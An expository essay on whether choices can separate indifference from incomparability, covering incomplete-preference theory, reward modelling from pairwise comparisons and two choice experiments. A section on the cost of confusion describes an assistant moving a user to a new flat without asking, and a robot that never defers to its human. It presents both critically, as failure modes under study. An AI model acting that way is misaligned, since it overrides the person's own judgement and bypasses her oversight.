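# Can value learning tell indifference from incomparability in human choice data?

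## Indifference, incomparability and what a single choice shows

Decision theorists describe what a person wants with a preference relation, which records how she ranks her options. Textbook economics assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. The founders of modern utility theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, already had doubts about this assumption. In a remark that opens Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), they said it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two alternatives she prefers nor say that they are equally desirable.

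Such a person has incomplete preferences, and the two options are incomparable for her (economists also speak of indecisiveness). From the outside she looks much like someone who is indifferent, who has compared the two options and found them equal. Either person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, or let a friend decide. But if one option improves, the indifferent person should choose it, while the person who could not rank the options may still be unable to.

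The difference matters to economists who judge policies by people's choices. It also matters to value learning, the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from her behaviour or judgements, because value-learning systems rely mostly on choices. Economists have studied for much longer than value-learning researchers which kinds of choices, if any, can distinguish indifference from incomparability.

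### Five flats

A person looking for a flat scores each one on quiet and light, in that order: A = (6,2), A′ = (6,2), A+ = (7,2), B = (2,6) and B+ = (2,7). A′ is a duplicate of A, A+ is slightly quieter than A, and B+ is slightly lighter than B. She has no exchange rate between quiet and light, so she ranks one flat above another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

The basic notion is weak preference. Write x ≽ y when she judges x at least as good as y, which for her means that x scores at least as high as y on quiet and on light. The other relations follow from this one:

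- Strict preference, x ≻ y: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- Indifference, x ∼ y: x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.
- Incomparability, x ∥ y: neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds.

Her relation is transitive, meaning that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together give x ≽ z. It would be complete if no pair ever fell under the last line of the list. Five flats make ten pairs, and most of them do fall there:

| Relation | Pairs |
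| --- | --- |
| Strict preference | A+ over A, A+ over A′, B+ over B |
| Indifference | A and A′ |
| Incomparability | A and B, A and B+, A′ and B, A′ and B+, A+ and B, A+ and B+ |

Only one pair in ten is a case of indifference, and only because one flat duplicates another. The economist Michael Mandler thinks this is typical. In the *Introduction* to his book *Economics without Preferences* (2025), he argues that in the classical theory, where goods come in continuous amounts and more is always better, the options exactly as good as a given one form a thin curve among all the options. People should therefore almost never be indifferent. Yet they often say they are, like the couple in his example who each leave the choice of film to the other. Mandler concludes that such people usually cannot rank the films. His argument is strong against exact ties but weaker as evidence for incomparability,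 because people who fail to notice small differences would also say they are indifferent.

### The small-improvement test

The definitions can expose a false claim that two options are equally good. If A and B were equally good, then A+, which is better than A, would also be better than B. (A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B give A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B would give A ≽ A+, and A+ would not be strictly better than A.) But the person cannot rank A+ (7,2) against B (2,6), so A and B are not equally good. The prediction does hold for A′, since the person immediately ranks A+ above it.

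Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, a name Ruth Chang gave it. In Joseph Raz's version, a person compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist and thinks neither is better. The person still does not think the legal career would be better if it were slightly improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version for preferences to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a 1958 statement by Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa.

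The test can rule out indifference but cannot establish it. If the person still cannot rank the pair after the improvement, she was not indifferent. But a large enough improvement can let her rank options that were incomparable. A and B are incomparable, for example, yet improving A to (6,6) makes it better than B. The improvement therefore has to be small, and nobody knows in advance how small. Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, avoids this problem by considering all improvements and worsenings at once. He defines two options as indifferent when the same options are better than each of them and the same options are worse. He shows that this is equivalent to a condition about sequences of trades. A and A′ meet the definition. A and B do not, because A+ is better than A but not better than B.

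A threshold model can produce the same pattern without any conflict between quiet and light. The person has a single utility scale but doesn't notice differences below some size. For example, A could have a utility of 8, B 8.6 and A+ 9.2, and she could miss any difference of 1 or less. She notices that A+ is better than A because the gap is 1.2. She can't separate B from either A or A+ because each of those gaps is 0.6, so on this test alone she looks like someone with incomparable options.

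Comparing B+ with A distinguishes her from the person with no exchange rate. If she notices that B+ is better than B, B+ must lie above 9.6, which is more than 1 above A, so she must prefer B+ to A. Whatever the values, if the threshold is fixed, a noticeable improvement to A and a noticeable improvement to B cannot both leave the pair unranked. The person with no exchange rate cannot rank A+ against B or B+ against A. Anyone using the test should therefore try improving each option in turn.

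Some philosophers deny that the argument shows incomparability. Some say that the options are comparable but the person doesn't know how they compare. John Broome and others hold that "better" is vague, so that one of the three ordinary relations obtains but it is indeterminate which. Chang accepts the argument but thinks that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Someone studying choices doesn't have to settle these disputes, which are mostly about value. If a person ranks neither option above the other and does not judge them equal, the options are incomparable for her in the economists' sense, whatever the reason. The appeal to ignorance does matter in practice, though, because a helpful system could supply the missing facts if those are all she lacks.

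### Many utilities instead of one

Economists usually write complete preferences as a single utility function u, with x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Incomplete preferences have no such function, because any two numbers are either equal or in some order. The standard repair is a set of utility functions, U, together with a demand for unanimity:

$$x \succeq y \iff u(x) \ge u(y) \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

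For the five flats, U needs only two members, the quiet score and the light score. A scores higher than B on quiet, 6 to 2, and B scores higher than A on light, 6 to 2, so U does not rank them.

A larger set gives the same preferences and makes the effect of a small improvement easier to see. Let U contain every weighted average of the two scores, with weight w on quiet and 1 − w on light, for w between 0 and 1. A then scores 2 + 4w and B scores 6 − 4w, so A is ahead when w exceeds 1/2. A+ scores 2 + 5w, so it is ahead of B when w exceeds 4/9. The extra point of quiet lowers the weight at which the options tie from 0.50 to about 0.44, and many weights still favor each of A+ and B.

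A more decided person might find only the weights from 0.45 to 0.55 reasonable. She also cannot rank A and B, but A+ ranks above B under all of her weights, so the improvement from A to A+ is too large to reveal her incomparability. A smaller improvement, to a flat at (6.1, 2), would reveal it.

This representation developed over several decades. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot compare everything. As Nielsen and Rigotti summarise it, the options are lotteries with known odds, and one lottery ranks above another only if its expected utility is higher for every function in the set. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, replaced the single utility number with a vector of utilities for preferences he calls "not too incomplete". Dubra, Maccheroni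 and Ok (2004) extended and clarified Aumann's treatment of lotteries. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, adds a psychological interpretation in which a person regards several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide and reaches no verdict when they conflict.

Truman Bewley put the disagreement in her beliefs instead of her tastes. In his version there is one utility function u and a set Π of probability distributions, and for two uncertain prospects p and q

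$$p \succeq q \iff \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(p)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(q)] \ \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

The flats example fits this version too. Suppose that next year the person will care only about quiet if she works at home and only about light if she works in an office. Flat A is then worth 6 if she works at home and 2 if she works in an office, the weight w becomes the probability that she works at home, and the arithmetic doesn't change. If she can say only that this probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, she can't rank A against B or A+ against B. Asking her employer where she will work might let her rank them, whereas no fact about her job would settle a conflict of tastes. Nielsen and Rigotti also describe a model by Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) that has both a set of utilities and a set of beliefs.

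A person's set of beliefs does not determine what she chooses when those beliefs rank her options differently. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* therefore adds a separate assumption of inertia, under which the person has a status quo and leaves it only for something she prefers.

### One choice

Suppose she must choose between flats A and B. If she is indifferent, both flats are best and she may rationally choose either. If she cannot rank them, neither is worse than the other and she may again rationally choose either, but she needs a completion rule, a way of picking when she must choose and cannot rank. She might toss a coin, take the first flat on the list, or go by whatever is on her mind that morning. A single choice does not show whether she used such a rule. If she chooses A and made no mistake, an observer can infer only that she does not strictly prefer B. She may prefer A, find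 the two equal, or be unable to rank them.

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, states the general result that for one-shot choices "there can be no behavioral distinction between indifference and incompleteness". Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, makes the same point about forced choices. Whatever an undecided person selects from a pair, she could also have selected with complete preferences. The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same data, so no number of such choices can separate them. Letting her answer "either" does not help, because an indifferent person and an undecided person can both say it.

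Asking about every pair once may not help either. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) recounts Szpilrajn's theorem that any partial order extends to a total one. So an undecided person can always settle her unranked pairs in a way that fits one complete ranking. For instance, she could add up the two scores and break ties in favour of quiet, which puts A+ first, then B+, then A and A′ together, then B. Her ten answers would match those of someone who held that ranking, so nobody could tell from the answers which person gave them.

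The small-improvement test does not solve this problem on its own, because it depends on what she can rank, and a choice shows only what she took. If she takes B from a menu of A+ and B, perhaps she prefers B. To reach a contradiction, an observer needs at least two choices and an assumption that links them. Suppose she chooses A from a menu of A and B, and on another occasion chooses B from a menu of A+ and B. If her preferences were complete and stable, these choices would mean A ≽ B and B ≽ A+, hence A ≽ A+, which is false. Her preferences might be incomplete, but she might instead have been inattentive or changed her preferences between the choices. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to use choice behaviour to tell the two conditions apart after relaxing the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual consistency condition on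 choices.

### What value learning does with choices

A value-learning system takes in behaviour or judgements and returns a function that assigns a number to each option or outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations, such as a record of somebody driving, and infers a reward function that would explain them. Preference learning takes comparisons between options and fits a utility or reward function to them.

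Preference learning is central to training large language models. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the usual procedure. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human annotator picks the one she prefers. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which predicts what people would pick, and then use it to adjust the language model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning as the standard method for this adjustment.

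The classical model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice:

$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

When two options have equal utility, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher option's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model on this formula as logistic regression on reward differences. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only the differences between scores matter, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a raw score means nothing by itself.

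*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which people violate the assumption that a single function lies behind their picks. They choose in cycles, and annotators disagree with one another. Incomparability also violates it, because one number can only be greater than, smaller than or equal to another, while the person has a fourth relation, "cannot rank". If "cannot rank" is recorded as "equal", then A equals B and B equals A+, so A equals A+, and the record loses the one thing she was sure of, that A+ is better than A. *Why Not Subagents?*, an Alignment Forum post, raises the same difficulty with pizza toppings instead of flats.

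How a fitted model handles the conflict depends on which comparisons the data include. Suppose she picks A and B equally often, and picks A+ over A 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly, with scores of 0 for A and B and 2.94 for A+. It also predicts she will pick A+ over B 95% of the time, although nobody asked her to compare those two.

Suppose now that somebody does put that choice to her, equally often, and she splits evenly again. No three scores reproduce all three frequencies. The best fit places A at 0, B at 0.66 and A+ at 1.33, and predicts 79 per cent for A+ over A and 66 per cent for both A+ over B and B over A. All three predictions are wrong. An analyst who checked the fit would notice a problem, but a system that only looks for the highest score would still choose A+. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*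 (2026) adds separate terms for indifference and incomparability to the formula, which requires annotators who can give more than two answers.

### What the confusion costs

Suppose the person lives in B and an assistant that manages her housing finds A+. If the assistant has recorded A and B as equally good, it will infer that A+ is better than B, because A+ is better than A, and move her without asking. She gains five points of quiet and loses four of light, a trade she never judged to be an improvement. If she had been living in A′ instead, the same inference would have been correct and asking her would have wasted her time. An assistant that treated every lack of preference as incomparability would make the opposite mistake and ask her needlessly about duplicates.

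She does not rank B above A+ either, so it is fair to ask how bad the move is. If the assistant gives a higher number to any flat she strictly prefers, and only ever moves her to a flat with a higher number, no series of moves can land her in a flat that she ranks below the one she started in. Free swapping between unranked flats is riskier, as Mandler's work on sequences of trades shows. The harm is that the assistant has decided for her how much light a given amount of quiet is worth, and has presented that decision as hers.

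Benavoli and colleagues show how such an assistant can end up with no reason to consult her. In their game, a robot finds an alternative to the status quo and can implement it at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts the change or switches the robot off. They assume that when she is forced to choose between incomparable options, she averages her two utilities with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. To the robot, she then looks like a person with one utility function who makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the options trade one utility more sharply against the other.

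In the flats example, suppose her weight on quiet averages 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the average weight, B is worth 4 and A+ is worth 4.5. She takes A+ whenever her weight exceeds 4/9, which happens about 71 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain of these averages expects 4.5 from moving her to A+ and 4 from leaving her in B. It expects 0.71 × 4.5 + 0.29 × 4, or about 4.36, from deferring to her, because it counts every choice to stay in B as an error. It therefore moves her to A+ without deferring.

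The paper shows that a robot without uncertainty never finds it best to defer to a person who looks error-prone, and that a fully rational person looks error-prone when forced to choose between incomparable options. If she can report incomparability and the robot has a vector of utilities, deferring to her is never worse than acting alone. The authors call current alignment practice "flawed from the start" because annotators generally have no way to say that two answers are incomparable. The game doesn't support a claim that strong, because it doesn't show how often annotators meet such pairs.

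A robot that tracks its own uncertainty may still defer, so the failure is partly due to overconfidence. But more data of the same kind would not fix the problem, because each additional forced choice between A+ and B makes the robot more certain of the average and gives it less reason to ask.

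## Comparing choices across several menus

A person who must name one flat leaves out any others she would have been happy with. Suppose she instead marks every flat she would accept from each menu. Economists call the complete record of her answers a choice correspondence, and write C(S) for the options she accepts from a menu S. If she makes no mistakes, she should accept an option whenever nothing else on the menu is better:

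$$C(S) = \{x \in S : \text{no } y \in S \text{ satisfies } y \succ x\}$$

Economists call this rule undominated choice. It works for both complete and incomplete preferences, so two people can both follow it and still choose differently. Suppose two people agree that A+ = (7,2) is better than A = (6,2), but one finds A and B = (2,6) equally good while the other cannot rank A and B.

| Menu | Accepted by the indifferent person | Accepted by the undecided person |
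| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+, B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+, B |

The indifferent person and the undecided person choose differently once A+ and B are on the same menu. The indifferent person turns B down, as the small-improvement argument predicts. The undecided person still accepts B but turns down A, which she accepted when A and B were the only two flats.

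That combination breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. For people who can accept several options, the axiom says that a person accepts an option y from a menu S containing it if *some* option she accepts from S also appears on a menu from which she accepts y. The undecided person accepts B from the menu of A, A+ and B, and she accepts A from the menu of A and B. So the axiom requires her to accept A from the larger menu too, but she doesn't.

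The requirement is reasonable for someone with complete preferences. If she accepts A when B is available, A is at least as good as B. If she accepts B from S, B is at least as good as everything on S, and therefore so is A. The second step fails for the undecided person, because she accepts B without thinking it at least as good as A+.

### A weaker axiom

Eliaz and Ok replace the weak axiom with one that she can satisfy, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. In the wording used above, it changes "some" to "every". For any menu S and any y in S:

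$$\big[\text{for every } x \in C(S) \text{ there is a menu } T \text{ with } x \in T \text{ and } y \in C(T)\big] \;\Rightarrow\; y \in C(S)$$

She may now reject an option as long as she accepts another option from the same menu and never accepts the first when the second is available. She accepts A+ from the menu of three and never accepts A when A+ is available, so the axiom no longer requires her to accept A from that menu.

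The weaker axiom still forbids many patterns of choice. Suppose she accepts both A and B+ = (2,7) when they are the only flats, but accepts only B+ once B joins them. B is worse than B+ and unranked against A, so it gives her no reason to drop A. Shoppers sometimes behave this way, and marketing researchers call the extra option a decoy. The axiom rules out this pattern because B+ is the only flat she accepts from the larger menu, and she accepted A from the smaller menu when B+ was also available. If there are finitely many options and an observer sees which ones she accepts from every menu, she satisfies the axiom exactly when there is some transitive preference, complete or not, under which she always accepts all the undominated options and no others.

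Eliaz and Ok can define incomparability by behaviour for people who satisfy this condition. A person is indecisive between x and y if she accepts both when they are the only options, but responds to them differently when each is paired with some third option. A and B meet this definition, because she turns down A when A+ is available but still accepts B. A and its duplicate A′ do not, because she responds to both in the same way whichever of the other three flats she sees each one with.

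### Incomparability that no menu reveals

The definition works only if a third option separates the pair, and there may not be one. Without A+ and B+, only flats A, A′ and B remain. The undecided person then accepts every flat on every menu, and so does someone who finds all three equally good. More generally, incomparable options look equally good in every menu if the same options are better than each and the same options are worse, which is Mandler's definition of indifference.

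Eliaz and Ok call a preference regular if it contains no such hidden pairs. Every incomparable pair must have a third option that is better than one and not better than the other, or worse than one and not worse than the other. All six incomparable pairs among the five flats meet this condition. For example, A+ distinguishes A from B because it is better than A and not better than B, and A distinguishes A+ from B+ because it is worse than A+ and not worse than B+.

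Ribeiro and Riella (2016), in *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference*, show that this condition adds no restriction if the aim is only to explain a choice correspondence. Whenever some incomplete preference explains a person's answers, a regular one does too, because undominated choice depends only on which options are strictly better than which. An analyst can therefore relabel every hidden pair as indifferent without changing any predictions.

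Conversely, any indifference an analyst finds might be an incomparability that no available option exposes. So choices across menus can rule out that two options are equally good, but can never confirm it. Assuming indifference is harmless for duplicate flats, but much less safe for two jobs that merely looked interchangeable among the six on an experimenter's list. The obvious way to check would be to add slightly improved versions of each job.

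### Thresholds again

The person in the earlier threshold-model example also breaks the weak axiom. Her utilities are 8 for A, 8.6 for B and 9.2 for A+, and her threshold is 1. From the menu of A, A+ and B, she turns down A because A+ is noticeably better, and accepts both A+ and B. Her answers match the undecided person's on every menu in the table. She also satisfies Eliaz and Ok's axiom and counts as indecisive between A and B under their definition. Yet her utilities rank B above A, and researchers might hope to recover that ranking through value learning.

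A chain of improvements to A can exclude a constant threshold. Add a still quieter flat, A++ = (8,2), and let t be the threshold, so that she ranks x above y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t. If she notices each improvement in the chain, then

$$u(A{+}{+}) > u(A{+}) + t > u(A) + 2t$$

Now suppose she ranks neither A nor A++ against B. B is then at most t above A, and A++ is at most t above B, so

$$u(A{+}{+}) \le u(B) + t \le u(A) + 2t$$

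The two lines contradict each other, because B cannot lie within one threshold of both ends of a chain more than two thresholds long. No such contradiction arises for the person with no exchange rate, since (8,2) is still worse than (2,6) on light.

The threshold might vary, however. She may have visited the quiet flats but know B only from an advertisement, so she notices only a very large difference from B. If each option y has its own threshold t(y), she ranks x above y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t(y). Suppose A, A+ and A++ have utilities of 8, 9.2 and 10.4 and a threshold of 1 each, while B has a utility of 7 and a threshold of 4. She notices both improvements. But a quiet flat would need a utility above 11 to rank above B, and B would need a utility above 9 to rank above even A. She therefore ranks B neither above nor below any of the three, so this model fits the chain.

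Improving both flats, which was enough to exclude a fixed threshold, excludes this kind too. Suppose she notices that A+ is better than A and that B+ is better than B, but cannot rank A+ against B or B+ against A. Her answers about A give

$$u(A{+}) > u(A) + t(A) \ge u(B{+})$$

because A+ clears A's threshold and B+ does not. Her answers about B give

$$u(B{+}) > u(B) + t(B) \ge u(A{+})$$

for the same reason with the flats exchanged. So A+ would have to lie both above and below B+. Improving both flats is therefore the more powerful test. The chain is still useful when only one of the two options comes in better versions.

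A defender of the single scale can still let the threshold depend on the pair. The chooser might notice tiny differences between two quiet flats but miss enormous ones between a quiet flat and a light one. If the threshold can vary freely across pairs, one scale can reproduce any incomplete preference. The defender can take any scale that puts better options higher, then set the threshold at zero for every ranked pair and at some huge number for every unranked pair. No set of menus can refute that model, but it makes no predictions of its own.

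### When she may name only one flat

Most records of choice contain one pick per menu. Such picks can still refute complete preferences if they form a cycle. Suppose an experimenter forces the person to choose from four pairs, and she takes A+ over A, B+ over B, A over B+ and B over A+. If she has complete and stable preferences and makes no errors, whatever she takes is at least as good as what she leaves:

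$$A{+} \succeq A \succeq B{+} \succeq B \succeq A{+}$$

No complete and stable preference explains the four picks, because it would have to rank all the options in the loop as equally good, and A+ is better than A.

The argument needs a reason, independent of the picks, to say that A+ is better than A. The pick of A+ over A isn't enough, because someone indifferent among all four flats could have made the same picks. Here the reason is that A+ is the same flat but quieter. Many experiments offer no comparable reason. Bouacida (2021) notes in *Identifying Choice Correspondences* that applying the weak axiom to single picks assumes that every pick reveals a strict preference.

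The four-flat cycle also rules out thresholds, whether constant or specific to each option. Taking A over B+ shows that she does not notice B+ to be better than A, and taking B over A+ shows that she does not notice A+ to be better than B. Together with the two noticeable improvements, these are the conditions that produced the contradiction above. A shorter cycle, A over B, B over A+ and A+ over A, would not rule out thresholds, because a person with a constant threshold could make all three choices.

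An undecided person may not produce a cycle, though, because her choices between unranked options can all fit one complete ranking. Even if she tosses a fair coin for each unranked pair, she makes both of the picks needed for a cycle only one time in four. So the absence of cycles is weak evidence that her preferences are complete. Cycles are good evidence that her preferences are incomplete only if carelessness and changes of mind are unlikely.

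A cycle is not necessarily irrational, either. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that a person's judgements of what is better should be transitive, but that her choices need not be if those judgements have gaps. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, build on this separation by describing each person with two relations. One contains the rankings she is sure of, and may have gaps. The other records what she picks from each pair, and may contain cycles. To keep the two consistent, they require that if she picks x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, she also picks x over z.

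Under this condition, someone in the cycle who picks A over B+ should be willing to pick A over B, and someone who picks B over A+ should be willing to pick B over A. A person who is willing to take either flat meets both requirements. The theory allows for thresholds as well as indecision, so a good fit would not show which is at work. When Nishimura and Ok infer the sure rankings from choices, they recover the version with the least indecisiveness that the choices allow, so the person may be unsure of more than that version implies.

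All these tests assume that the analyst can choose which menus a person faces. An analyst working from records of ordinary behaviour has only the menus that happened to come up. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that under those conditions, testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard and may even require infinite data.

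### Paying for every extra option

Experimenters who want to know every option a participant would accept have to give her a reason to mark them all, because she gains nothing by marking a second option if one is enough to earn her reward. Bouacida pays participants a small amount for each option they mark. They then receive one of their marked options, chosen at random, so marking a bad option is risky.

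Bouacida tried this with 214 subjects and four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and a memory exercise. The tasks make 11 menus of two or more, and subjects who could mark several tasks faced every menu at least twice, once with no bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent. Marking two tasks out of four, for example, earned half the full bonus. A subject may leave out an equally good task when there is no bonus, and may add a slightly worse one for the money when there is. If she marks the same tasks both times, Bouacida takes them to be exactly her best ones.

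The two sets coincided on every menu for 18 per cent of subjects. For another 40 per cent, the sets at least gave consistent lower and upper bounds. Most of the remaining subjects failed on only one or two menus, which could easily be slips. Subjects marked more than one task in 54 per cent of all choices, and only 15 per cent always marked a single task when there was no bonus.

Subjects showed little sign of using the option to choose several tasks the way an undecided person would. Among the unusually consistent minority whose best tasks Bouacida could identify on every menu, 97 per cent satisfied the weak axiom. In the choices made with the one-cent bonus, only 40 per cent of subjects satisfied it, compared with 57 per cent of the subjects who had to name exactly one task. With so many violations, incomplete preferences could have explained much more of the data than complete ones, but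 neither they nor a threshold for noticing differences explained appreciably more.

A single complete ranking, combined with a standard of acceptability that shifts from menu to menu, explained the data in 96 per cent of cases. This model is flexible enough to reproduce everything the undecided person does in the table above. If she ranks A+ first, B second and A third, her standard can shift so that she accepts A+ and B from the menu of three, both flats when B is paired with either A or A+, and only A+ when the choice is between A and A+.

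Two larger menus would expose the difference. From A, A+ and B, the undecided person accepts A+ and B but rejects A, which a shifting standard on one scale can explain only if B ranks above A. From A, B and B+, she accepts A and B+ but rejects B, which requires A to rank above B. No single ranking can do both. Since the shifting standard explained 96 per cent of Bouacida's cases, at most 4 per cent can have contained this pattern. But none of the four tasks was an improved version of another, so the pattern could appear only if a subject happened to rank the tasks within two pairs but not across them, and the experiment could have missed a lot of incomparability.

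### Fifty menus of gift cards

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reached a more favourable result for incomplete preferences. Subjects chose among six pairs of £10 gift cards from well-known shops. Each subject saw all 50 possible menus of two, three or four pairs and could mark as many pairs as they liked on each menu. The analysis covers 273 people in two treatments. The 138 in the forced treatment had to mark at least one pair on every menu. The 135 in the free treatment could also decline to choose, at a small cost and without learning anything more about the cards.

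At the end, the computer drew one menu at random for payment. In the forced treatment, a subject who had marked some but not all of the options on that menu picked one to take home. She also received £2.40 if she picked something she had marked earlier, and £1.20 otherwise. If she had marked everything, the experimenter chose for her at random and she received £2.40.

Gerasimou compared each subject's answers with three models. The first is utility maximisation with complete preferences, in which ties are possible. The other two, undominated choice and dominant choice, assume incomplete preferences. Under dominant choice, a person marks only options at least as good as everything else on the menu and declines to choose if there are none. Someone indifferent between A and B therefore marks both, while someone who cannot rank them marks neither.

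To measure fit, Gerasimou gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right. The distance between the options a subject marked and the options a model predicts is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of options in both sets}}{\text{number of options in either set}}$$

If a model predicts that a subject will choose A+ and B and she marks only A+, the distance is 1/2. If she marks only A, it is 1. For each subject, a computer added up these distances over the 50 menus for every possible ranking of the six options and kept the ranking with the smallest total. There are more than 200,000 possible rankings, including those that leave some pairs of options uncompared. Gerasimou counted a subject as explained if her smallest total was 5 or less. Simulated subjects who answered at random never scored below 13.

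| Best model, if within a distance of 5 | Forced treatment | Free treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility maximisation | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) |
| Undominated choice, incomplete preferences | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) |
| Dominant choice, incomplete preferences | 0 | 37 (27%) |
| None of the three | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) |

Across both treatments, utility maximisation best explains 33 per cent of subjects and incomplete preferences 22 per cent. Gerasimou (2026) reports the same figures in the data archive of the same title. Ties between models went to utility maximisation, so the count for incomplete preferences is cautious in that respect.

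Of the 23 subjects whose choices best fitted the undominated-choice model, 16 had preferences that allow Eliaz and Ok's distinction between indifference and indecisiveness. Of the 37 whose choices best fitted the dominant-choice model, 30 had some indifference as well as incomparable pairs. Gerasimou describes this as the first empirical documentation of both distinctions. The undominated-choice results are still ambiguous about hidden pairs. For one subject, Gerasimou draws the preferences with and without indifferences, and both versions predict the same choices.

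The evidence from the forced treatment is thin. Its 16 incomplete-preference subjects were an average distance of 3.6 from their best model and about 5.0 from utility maximisation, a gap of only 1.4. A distance of 5.0 is right at the cut-off for counting as explained, so complete preferences come close to explaining these subjects too. In the free treatment the gap was 5.7, which is much more convincing. Much of that gap must come from declined menus, because utility maximisation never predicts declining, so each refusal adds a full point to its distance.

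The payment rule also works differently in small and large menus. If a subject marks both options in a menu of two, one is chosen at random. In a menu of three, she can mark two and still choose between them later, without losing anything. Forced-treatment subjects marked more than one option in 16 per cent of two-option menus and 54 per cent of three-option menus.

That jump is larger than any of the three models allows. In all of them, if two options are both acceptable on a larger menu, they are also both acceptable on a menu of just those two. There are 15 menus of two and 20 menus of three, and each two-option menu fits inside four of the three-option ones. So the share of three-option menus with several marks can be at most three times the share for pairs (15 × 4 / 20 = 3), or 49 per cent. In the free treatment the share is 48 per cent, also above its maximum of 41. Some subjects were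 probably marking extra options to keep them open, and Gerasimou acknowledges that they had little reason, apart from the effort, not to mark inferior ones.

Comparing the treatments hints at what undecided people do when they cannot decline. In two-option menus, free-treatment subjects declined 12 per cent of the time. They marked a single option 9 percentage points less often than forced-treatment subjects, and both options only 3 points less often. If the two groups were otherwise alike, most people who would have declined marked a single option when declining was not allowed. That is a problem for undominated choice as a description of behaviour, because that theory predicts that they would mark both. Lists of acceptable options therefore probably understate how often people are undecided.

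Free-treatment subjects were also more consistent when they chose. Seventeen never contradicted utility maximisation in the menus where they marked something, compared with five in the forced treatment. Of those 17, 14 had declined at least once. Declining leaves fewer chances to be inconsistent, but simulated subjects who declined the same menus and marked options at random in the others were almost never as consistent.

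### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the option to decline, which Bouacida did not offer. Of Gerasimou's 60 subjects with incomplete preferences, 37 fitted the dominant choice model, which differs from utility maximisation only when people can decline. Gerasimou's forced-choice treatment is the fairer comparison with Bouacida's experiment, and in that treatment the share of subjects with incomplete preferences falls to 12 per cent.

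Most of the remaining difference between the two studies reflects how much error each analysis tolerated. Bouacida tested whether a subject's choices satisfied a model exactly, while Gerasimou allowed the equivalent of five wrong answers in 50. The studies agree rather well on exact fit, since undominated choice with incomplete preferences wasn't the best perfect explanation for any of Gerasimou's 273 subjects, though seven people in the free treatment fit dominant choice perfectly.

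The designs also differed in their chances of detecting incomparability. For each pair of tasks in Bouacida's experiment, there were two other tasks that might separate the pair, while each pair of options in Gerasimou's had four. The one-cent bonus may also have led Bouacida's subjects to choose additional tasks they thought slightly worse. That would produce violations of the weak axiom that are easy to explain with a shifting standard but not with incomplete preferences.

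In both experiments, preferences seemed to become more definite with experience. Bouacida gave some subjects a sentence about each task, others a video, and others a chance to practise, and found that better-informed subjects had more strict preferences. Gerasimou fitted the models separately to the first and last 25 menus. In the forced treatment, 50 of the 77 subjects whose choices the models explained kept the same best model throughout, and another 14 moved from undominated choice with incomplete preferences to utility maximisation. In the free treatment, only 15 of 74 kept the same model, 17 moved from incomplete preferences to utility maximisation, and 8 moved the other way. So when Gerasimou's method recovers an incomplete preference from all 50 menus, the subject may still have been making up her mind during the first half.

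## Refusing or postponing a choice

Suppose a letting agent offers the person flats A = (6,2) and B = (2,6). She can sign for either one today, or pay £10 to decide next week. If she finds the flats equally good, she should sign today, because A today is better than A next week with £10 less. Since B is only as good as A, A today is also better than B next week with £10 less.

If she cannot rank the flats, only half of that argument holds. A today is still better than A minus £10, but she cannot rank it against B minus £10. So if she pays for more time, that suggests incomparability, as long as nothing else makes waiting worth the money, and most of the difficulty with deferral data is in meeting that condition.

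### Declining as a test

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias, could not choose between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either one had it been the only one there. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, uses this story to introduce a model of someone who declines because she cannot rank. She follows the dominant-choice rule that Gerasimou later tested with gift cards:

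$$C(S) = \{x \in S : x \succeq y \text{ for every } y \in S\}$$

If nothing on the menu qualifies, C(S) is empty and she declines.

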